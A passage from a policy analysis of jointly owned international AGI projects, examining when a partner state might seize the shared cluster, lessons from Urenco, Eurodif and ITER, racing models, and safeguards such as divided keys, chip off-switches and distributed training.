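### A prize that prevents retaliation

The threshold of 150 assumes that the seizer falls back to U. Suppose instead that the prize is an AI system so powerful that nobody can punish its owner, who then keeps all of V. In the formula, V takes the place of U:

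(25 − 100)/(1 − 0.9) = −750

The threshold is now negative, so the partner gains from seizure even if W is zero and would accept a one-time loss of up to 750 to carry it out. The project needn't run well afterwards, since the partner still gains if more than a quarter of V survives the others' departure.

Nor does the partner have to be sure of success. Staying is worth 250. Success is worth 1,000, and failure leaves it with its outside option, worth 100. If p is the chance of success, seizure pays when

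1,000p + 100(1 − p) > 250

which means any chance above one in six.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies similar reasoning to agreements between rival states. In its simple model, the most stable agreement is the one that adds least to the first defector's chance of winning.

Partners who expect to be powerless after one of them breaks away have a reason to act before it happens. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a world in which countries hold back because each threatens to sabotage the others' AI projects. The institute thinks this arrangement stays stable only while countries can see into one another's projects and are able to sabotage them. Co-owners would see more than rivals do, but a project with excellent security would be harder for them to sabotage.

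### Is frontier AI winner-take-most?

All of this matters only if the gain from breaking away could be that large. The claim that it could be depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that high fixed costs favour a few large AI producers, because serving one more customer costs little. They take the $500 billion Stargate plan for data centres and Amazon's $8 billion stake in Anthropic as signs that investors expect lasting advantages. They are right about costs, and the sums have grown since. But high fixed costs can still leave room for two or three producers, as they have in large airliners. Investors have also backed competing companies, which can't all win.

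AI also speeds up AI research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it is better than human scientists in every field. The scenario assumes that this takes 18 months at full speed, with the first half of the progress taking about 15. A laboratory that stayed three months behind would therefore be only halfway when the leader finished, leaving an enormous gap in ability. Gan also assumes that quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its pace, so a laboratory that spends more doesn't speed up in proportion.

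It is more doubtful that a lead grows. Abecassis and colleagues list the burdens of following closely behind: the follower lacks the leader's revenue, its whole economy runs on weaker models, and its government has to keep paying subsidies. But DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within about four months, xAI built one of the largest clusters in the world within a few years of starting, and Moonshot AI was still giving away strong models in November 2026. Because its own plan requires latecomers to catch up, the Blueprint has to cite cases like DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close to the frontier for less money. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) accepts that winner-take-all assumptions may fail if several actors arrive at about the same time, or if spying and independent discovery make a monopoly impossible.

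The last premise is that a lead turns into power. MacAskill and Hadshar argue in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026) that the first project to build AGI would decide what its AI obeys, and that the AI might soon improve itself into superintelligence. The project could then automate almost the whole economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. They call this speculative, and the first possible outcome they list is "not much", in which bottlenecks limit progress, competitors catch up and real-world effects come slowly.

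AI's effects could well be slow, as factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor. If one partner seized the cluster but needed several years to turn its model into weapons and industry, the others would have that long to respond.

The evidence so far fits a close race better than one competitor pulling far ahead. It can't settle whether one could, because that claim is about a stage at which AI does nearly all the research itself. Even if the claim is wrong, a partner may act on it if its leaders believe it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Leaders who saw falling behind that way would be unlikely to let a treaty stop them from breaking away.

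### Fuel, prestige and data

A partner had much less to gain by breaking away from an enrichment or basic science consortium than from a jointly owned AI cluster. Anyone who seized Eurodif's plant would have got reactor fuel, which was soon cheap to buy elsewhere. A bomb is worth far more, but a country with its first bomb still faces countries that have many.

A partner country would gain almost nothing by seizing ITER, because it is already due to receive all of the results. The United States, for example, pays about 9 percent of the construction costs and gets access to all of the technology and science, according to US ITER's *Project History*.

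Prestige is hard to steal too. A physicist who announced a discovery from a stolen accelerator would not get much applause.

### Partners that walked out

France never belonged to Urenco, though the two are sometimes described as a partnership that split. *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, recounts how France had looked for enrichment partners since 1954. Britain was willing until the United States objected. A plan with West Germany and Italy ended in 1958, when Charles de Gaulle came to power and did not want to bring the Germans closer to nuclear arms. In the 1960s Britain chose to develop the centrifuge with only the Dutch and West Germans, partly to undermine France's leading role in Europe, according to *Spinning into Europe* (2002).

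France then set up a study group for a large diffusion plant, and the three Urenco countries took part. They left in May 1973. They lost very little by leaving, since they had paid only for studies so far and had a better technology at home. France lost three potential customers and investors. In February 1974 a British minister told parliament that the three governments had approached France about coordinating their expansion plans (Hansard, 1974). Both sides still went ahead with their own plants.

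Going separately was expensive for France. Wikipedia's *Georges-Besse plant* gives a 1973 estimate of 7.4 billion francs for the plant and about 5 billion more for four reactors to power it. The European Commission (2004) described the technology as outdated and expensive. France got three decades of fuel under its own control. In November 2003, though, its state-owned company Areva agreed to buy half of Urenco's centrifuge maker, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

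Some of the partners who stayed in Eurodif did worse than those who left. Italy's share committed it to buying millions of separative work units a year, while its reactors needed only a few hundred thousand, so it sold part of its stake to France. Iran lent $1 billion in 1974 and cancelled its contracts after the revolution. It got back $1.6 billion in the 1991 settlement, which was worth less than the original loan because American prices had risen to more than two and a half times their 1974 level.

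Urenco also came close to splitting. In 1976 Brazil asked to buy 2 million SWU, about a tenth of Urenco's contracted deliveries. The Dutch thought Brazil's promises of peaceful use were too weak. According to SIPRI, Britain and West Germany signalled that they would end the partnership in 1981, the earliest date the treaty allowed, if they could not otherwise supply Brazil. West Germany also threatened to leave unless the partners gave up the veto. The Dutch parliament consented in 1978 but kept the right to refuse an export licence later. In 1981 Urenco announced that it would ship the uranium from Britain, where it needed no Dutch licence.

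The Dutch veto lost most of its force even though no partner left. A partner that can credibly threaten to leave may not have to break any rules, because the others will relax them. An AI project would face the same pressure from any member with a large cluster of its own.

The United States did leave ITER. By 1998 it had spent several hundred million dollars on the design, as had several of the other partners, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US finds new love of fusion*. The United States considered the projected cost of $10 billion and the construction plan unrealistic. Congress ordered the withdrawal and cut ITER funding from over $50 million to $12.2 million, which the American Institute of Physics says was for finishing the work and closing the project in an orderly way.

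After the United States left ITER, the other members carried on and redesigned the machine at about half the price. The National Academies describe the new design as only slightly less ambitious technically. Bush (2003), in *Statement on Joining the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor Collaboration*, announced that the United States would rejoin. By then it had missed the redesign, and Canada, Japan and the EU had already offered sites, but it otherwise lost very little by leaving. The project arguably gained, because its members could afford the new machine.

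Since its return, the United States has defected in a milder way, by paying less than its share, and the other partners put up with it. AIP reports that, at least until 2017, its yearly payments never came close to what a 9 percent share implied.

None of these countries gained the power to stop the rest from continuing. A country that leaves ITER delays the reactor but can rejoin later. If a partner left an AI project with a lead that the others could not close, it might have no project to rejoin and no reason to return.

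### Models of racing

A partner that breaks away turns one project into two competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster.

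A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety improves its chance of winning, which is worth (safety × e)/μ per unit cut. It also adds risk in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice alone, these are equal, so

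safety = μ/(e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know everybody's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

The race is safer with fewer teams and less enmity between them, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams. Knowledge of rivals' abilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts corners on safety. The breakup of a joint project is therefore dangerous, since the former partners would know each other's abilities very well and would probably be on bad terms. This situation corresponds to the third row, on the right.

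The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions, such as that teams choose once and can't stop halfway. Later studies reach conflicting conclusions about what happens when teams can respond to one another.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of a catastrophe does not deter a country from going first if the catastrophe would hit it whoever caused it. The country faces the same danger whether it goes first or second, so only the fear of being second affects its choice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. It argues that people overestimate the gains from winning, that racing makes the rival more likely to race, and that there are workable alternatives.

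In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, the firms hold back out of self-interest. In between, either can happen, and the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is harder if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

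Gan assumes that three racing laboratories run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. In this scenario, a common speed rule would cut the risk to about 4 percent by lengthening the race from 18 months to 69. If only one laboratory slowed down, that would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. But if every laboratory published its findings at once, all of them would slow to the common pace, since none could get ahead.

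Partners in a joint project could likewise share every result with all members the day it appears. Each member would then have less to grab for itself, but would also find it easier to manage alone. If shared findings raised U from 10 to 20 in the first example, the threshold would drop from 150 to 50. Immediate sharing therefore works better when the main worry is a secret lead than when members are already tempted to leave.

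### When the temptation peaks

W is small while a project is still building halls and ordering chips. It is probably largest just after a new model is shown to work, before the other partners have learned how good it is or been able to use it.

The future also matters, because a partner that expects the benefits to end soon has less to lose. If they stop after T years, the threshold becomes

(sV − U)(1 − dᵀ)/(1 − d)

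In the first example this is 98 with ten years to go, 28.5 with two and 15 with one. Forethought's draft treaty contains a date of this kind. Permanent arrangements must replace the interim ones within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. Waiting makes sense because people will know more by then about how to govern AGI. The project would also continue after that date, but a member that expected a smaller share from the talks would have a reason to act before them, when the prize might be near its peak.

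Forethought also wants the project to train models with perhaps three or ten times as much computing power as anyone would otherwise use. A big lead over outsiders would let the members slow down at dangerous moments, but that lead would be just as useful to a member that seized the project for itself.

A change of leader can matter as much as a change in technology. MacAskill and Hadshar give a rough calculation in which the leader of a democracy has a 20 percent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders would have to join in, the chance is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. This optimistically assumes that the four don't influence one another. It also assumes that none of them can do it alone. If the host country's leader can, the chance is 20 percent again, regardless of how many countries are partners.

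### Making it pay to stay

Giving a dangerous partner a larger share makes sense if only that partner could seize anything. Suppose four partners hold a quarter each, and three of them cut their shares to 20 percent each to raise the host's to 40 percent. The host's threshold doubles to 300, but each of the other partners' thresholds falls to 100.

With a 52 percent share, like the American one in Forethought's design, the threshold would be 420 if the outside option were still 10. But the United States has a far better outside option. If it were 45, the threshold would be only 70.

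Ownership shares are even less effective at keeping a partner in the project when seizing the prize would prevent the others from retaliating. In the earlier example, a seizure with an even chance of success is worth 550, so the partner would need more than 55 percent of the project to prefer staying. The others might then reasonably question whether to keep funding it.

Payments to the losers make defeat less frightening. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies one such payment, a promise by AI developers to share part of any enormous profits, starting from the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, compensation has the same effect as lowering e, the enmity between teams. Lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster with two fully informed teams from 67 to 42 percent.

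Forethought would offer something similar to countries outside the project that follow its rules. Besides their tenth of the equity, they would get cheap but restricted use of the models, a fair share of newly valuable resources, and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty. MacAskill and Hadshar give a practical reason for such promises, which is that countries that fear a world government run by others may steal the weights, skimp on safety or bomb the data centres.

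A guarantee that the winner will pay dividends to the losers is hard to enforce, because a winner strong enough to ignore sanctions can also stop paying, and the people who made the promise may no longer be in office. The guarantee is more believable if the weaker partners receive something valuable before the race is decided, such as chips on their own territory or several years' payments in advance. But this would also improve their outside options, making it a little easier for each of them to leave.

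## Off switches, divided keys and spread sites

Payments to the losers depend on the winner keeping its word. Forethought's design also has three safeguards meant to restrain a partner that breaks it. The founders would divide the key to the model's weights among themselves, all their leaders would have access to off switches for the data centres, and half of the computing capacity would be outside the United States. But the draft treaty at the end of Forethought's note includes only the last of these.

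### Dividing a key among nine founders

Encryption scrambles a file using a long random number called a key, and the file is useless to anyone without the key. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the same note, suggests dividing access using Shamir's secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

The simplest case requires two people to cooperate, and relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line but one point doesn't. Suppose the key is 7. The software picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line y = 7 + 3x. It does the arithmetic on a clock with eleven numbers, 0 to 10, so that 13 counts as 2. The heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3 are then 10, 2 and 5, and each holder gets one.

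The holders of shares 10 and 5 can work out that the slope is 3, step back from x = 1 to x = 0, and find the key, 7. The holder of 10 alone can't find the key, because each of the eleven possible keys fits that share with some slope. A key of 0 fits if the slope is 10, a key of 1 fits if the slope is 9, and so on.

To require six founders instead of two, the software uses a curve with five random coefficients:

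f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The nine founders receive the values f(1) to f(9), one each. Any six of these points determine the curve, and its height at x = 0 is the key. Any five points fit exactly one such curve for each possible key, so five founders who pool their shares learn nothing about the key. Four founders can therefore block its recovery by withholding their shares.

This gives the smaller founders more power than they have in ordinary votes. The United States would have 52 percent of the equity but only one of the nine key shares. The Five Eyes countries would have five shares, one fewer than required, so they would also need Germany, Japan, the Netherlands or South Korea. Those four could block them if all four refused.

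Divided keys also reduce the risk of theft. In the earlier illustration, nine sites each held a full copy and had a 2 percent yearly chance of theft, which made the chance of the model being stolen within five years 60 percent. If each site holds only a share, a thief has to rob six sites, and the chance falls to about 1 in 20,000 (again assuming the thefts are independent). But if four founders lose their shares, nobody can ever open the file, so each founder would need a backup of its share.

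Dividing a key among several people is a well-established method. Since 2010, seven people in different countries have each held part of a backup key for the internet's address system, and any five of them can combine their parts to recover it.

The nearest consortium precedent is Urenco's Joint Committee, where each government can refuse. A refusal there has only legal force, so a government that ignored it would still have a working plant. Without enough key shares, however, a host can't read the file even if it ignores the treaty. The two-thirds rule also stops one member from blocking everything, but it doesn't protect founders from pressure. The Dutch gave way over Brazil because their partners threatened to leave, and a government can hand over a key share for the same reason.

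### A running model is an open one

Divided keys protect a model's weights only while they are stored. To run the model, the operator has to decrypt it on machines in some country's territory, and if the members use it daily, it is decrypted every day. The weights are also in usable form at the site throughout training. The founders could encrypt the finished model, but the host would already have had a usable copy, at about the time when the temptation to break away is greatest.

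Large clusters break down too often for the founders to approve every decryption separately. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) tested a training method under the deliberately harsh assumption that each chip fails once a year on average. At that rate, a cluster of 150,000 chips would have a failure every three and a half minutes. Machines that restart have to reload the weights, so the site needs an automatic way to decrypt them, and in practice the six governments would consent only once, at the start.

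The founders could send their shares of the key only to protected areas inside the chips, which would rebuild it without showing it to the staff. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that this protection did not yet cover jobs that run on many GPUs at once, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. The paper's source for this dates from 2025, so newer chips may already cover such jobs. Even then, locks of this kind, like off switches, are weaker against anyone who physically holds the hardware.

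Divided keys are therefore most useful for models that nobody is running, such as backups or a finished model that the founders consider too dangerous to release.

### What an off switch would cut

Forethought doesn't specify what its switches would do. They could cut the electricity, the network or the chips' permission to work.

| What the switch cuts | What stops | How fast | What a host could prepare |
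|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Everything at the site | Seconds | Its own power supply, and staff to restore it |
| Outside network | Service to the partners, and training shared with other sites | Seconds | Very little, since the machines inside keep running |
| Chip licences | Each chip, when its permission runs out | Hours to days | A seizure just after a renewal, or a stock of chips that need no licence |

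Cutting only the outside network would be a poor response to a seizure, because the partners would lose the model and the host would keep it.

Cutting the power also erases the chips' memory. If the site stores the weights only in encrypted form, the host then needs six founders to restart the model. The off switch and the divided key are therefore much stronger together than apart, but only if the power cut also erases the key for routine restarts and the host hasn't already made an unencrypted copy of the weights.

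In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) gives a detailed design for licences. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits, and each circuit would control something the chip needs, such as a piece of its addition logic. A circuit generates a random number and sends it out, and whoever holds the signing key returns a licence that is valid only for that number. The circuit checks the signature and adds to an allowance, which shrinks with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops its part of the chip. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on.

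The chip therefore stops unless someone keeps approving its use. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded and disconnected. The circuits would be small enough that 10,000 of them would take up about half a percent of an H100.

Several governments could hold the signing key jointly, but they couldn't review each request. Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand circuits each, and two licences a day per circuit. That is two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second, so software would have to sign them. A government that wanted to object would have to notice a problem and stop the software, so the scheme still depends on early detection.

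The length of a licence is also a compromise. Petrie suggests licences that last days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop the whole cluster. By the timing test for misuse, that is too long to prevent a hacking campaign or the copying of the weights, but short enough to interrupt a training run of several months. An expired licence may not stop everything, either. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which chips without a valid licence fall to 1 percent of their performance. A million chips at 1 percent do as much work as 10,000 at full speed, which is too little for a frontier training run but enough to run about 250 copies of a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

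Control over new centrifuges is the closest thing Urenco's partners have to an off switch, but it doesn't let them stop the centrifuges already running. With licensed AI chips, a host would need regular deliveries of new licences to keep using the chips it already has, much as a reactor needs fuel.

### Who may press it

Forethought seems to mean that any one founder could use the switches alone. The switches would also cover all the project's data centres, including those outside the United States. An American government that wanted to break away could therefore seize the half on its own territory and shut down the other half with switches that were meant to restrain it as the host.

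Suppose each founder has a 2 percent chance per year of wrongly shutting down a site because of a false alarm, an unrelated dispute or a stolen password.

| Founders needed for a shutdown | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Allies a guilty host needs to prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 8 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 7 |
| 3 | 0.06% | 6 |
| 6 | Almost zero | 3 |

Requiring two or three founders to approve a shutdown looks best by these numbers, and it would stop the United States from switching off the foreign half alone. The risk of a wrongful shutdown would be higher than the table shows, because one false report could alarm several governments at once.

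Members that use the shared model in hospitals and tax offices have good reason to worry about this. France could withhold Iran's uranium because it hosted Eurodif. If each founder had a switch, nine governments would have similar power over one another. Ansari considers the main objection to remote shutdown political, since many states won't accept that someone abroad can disable their chips. There are proposals to divide the authority among several countries, but nobody has worked them out in detail.

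A switch that slows AI work by degrees would also help. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes hardware that does this, because a full shutdown disrupts every other workload on the system. Partners who were unsure what they were seeing would probably be more willing to slow the AI work than to shut down the site.

Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches. A footnote describes a milder variant, in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. But if the shares were proportional to the founders' investments, the eight smaller founders together would own only 22 percent of the founders' chips, and the United States could easily continue without them.

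### What half a cluster can do

Spreading the sites across countries limits how much of the cluster any one host can seize. This constrains a host that wants to train a model but hardly affects one that wants to run an existing model. The table divides a cluster the size of Colossus 2 as Forethought proposes, with half in the United States and an average of one sixteenth in each of the other eight founding states.

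| Part of the cluster | Time for a training run of 10^27 operations | Copies of a Kimi-sized model it could run |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 20 days | About 37,000 |
| Half | 39 days | About 18,000 |
| A sixteenth | More than 10 months | About 2,300 |

(The last column allows 40 H100s per copy, as before.)

A small founder that seized its own site couldn't do much at the frontier, but it could still run thousands of copies of the shared model. Smaller machines can be enough for a single copy. Nvidia (2026) describes running what it calls frontier-class models on eight DGX Sparks, desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory in total. That label is somewhat overstated, since Kimi K3.1 Pro wouldn't fit in that memory even at half a byte per parameter.

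The United States would lose some time at most, because it has about 72 percent of the world's AI computing on its territory and could replace the foreign half with other American clusters.

A site that runs a finished model is most like a Urenco plant, which can work alone. A shared cluster would be more like ITER only if a training run needed all the sites at once.

### Training across distant sites

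Until recently, a large training run needed its chips close together. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how this changed at Meta. The company trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building, and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several. About 11 percent of the data traffic now passes between buildings. Meta's next step is to connect regions that may be more than 200 kilometres apart, and its engineers have tested links of up to 500 kilometres using spools of fibre.

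Microsoft's plans go further. In November 2025, its *Infinite scale* announced a dedicated network between its largest AI sites, linking a data centre in Wisconsin with one in Atlanta, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the sites are meant to work together on a single job, but it reports no finished model trained this way.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a much larger hypothetical network of 23 American sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre, drawing 10 gigawatts in total. Each training step takes about five seconds, after which the sites exchange their results. Light in fibre covers the whole distance in 24 milliseconds, and with enough cable the exchange takes under a quarter of a second. A 100-day run would therefore last at most 105 days, and the network would add less than 1 percent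 to the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large sites where they can get the power, because those are simpler to run.

Linking sites across oceans is harder. Each link in that network would need about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a modern transatlantic cable, though this estimate assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters, about 25 times the size of Kimi. Partners in America, Europe and Asia would probably want a method that sends less data.

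Google DeepMind has a method for training a model across separate sites, called Decoupled DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model and sends its changes to a central program piece by piece in the background. The program combines whatever has arrived and sends the result back, without waiting for sites that are slow or absent. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions using 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which ordinary connections between data centres can supply. In the paper's tests, models of up to 9 billion parameters did about as well as models trained the usual way. Kimi is more than 200 times as large as the biggest of these models, so it is still unclear how useful the method would be at the frontier.

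If every site has to take part in each training step, any partner can stop the run by withdrawing. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the remaining sites continue, and in most of the tests one site was enough to keep the process going. Honest partners could therefore carry on after a host defected, but the host could also carry on without them. Each site also holds a complete copy of the model, so spreading the training would put the weights in more countries.

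Partners could divide the model instead of the data. In pipeline parallelism, each site holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next site. No country would then have the whole model, which is the closest an AI cluster could come to ITER. Li and colleagues found that pipelines between buildings can work less well for ordinary models, but better for models with many separate parts, called "experts", only a few of which are active at a time.

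Nobody seems to have tried splitting a model between sites as a safeguard, and it would make the model slower to use. A signal takes about 60 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic and back, so a model split between the two sides could generate at most 17 tokens a second for each user. That is tolerable for a chat but irritating for long tasks. The partners would also have to make sure no site ever stored a complete backup. Even then, a host with half the layers could perhaps retrain the missing ones for less than the cost of a new model.

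### How mature the chip controls are

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware controls by how close they were to use. Where sources disagreed, Ansari followed the more cautious one.

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Products in use | Counters that record a chip's work, checks that a chip runs its maker's signed software, cloud companies' power to suspend a customer |
| Tested, but not against cheats | Software that recognises AI training from power use and data traffic, with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates |
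| Needs engineering but no new research | Locating a chip by how quickly it answers distant servers |
| Plausible, without a working prototype | Off switches inside chips, tamper-resistant meters |
| Only an idea | Several governments jointly approving each training run |

Power switches and divided keys for stored files don't depend on new chips, so a consortium could have both from the start. The last two rows list the controls that would bind a host most tightly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a more ambitious version, also still only a concept, in which a small supervising processor sits with each AI chip in a sealed box and watches every instruction. Ansari lists basic unanswered questions about joint approval of training runs, such as who chooses the signatories and what happens when one doesn't reply.

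Many of the parts are familiar. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, which is technically close to a licence. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cautions that engineers still have to adapt such parts to AI and protect them against tampering. Resisting a government would take much stronger protection than stopping customers from using features they haven't paid for.

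Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, which would then take four more years to spread widely. A consortium could skip most of the second period because it needs the controls only in the chips it buys. It would also replace or outgrow those chips within a few years. But it would have to persuade a chipmaker to build the controls, and a host could still use chips from elsewhere.

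Ansari also argues that the controls only need to leave evidence of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, and don't have to be unbreakable. A seal on a uranium cylinder is easy to cut, but inspectors can see that someone has cut it. The partners in an AI cluster would have to know about tampering within hours, so the seals would need to report automatically, and the partners should treat a seal that stops reporting as broken.
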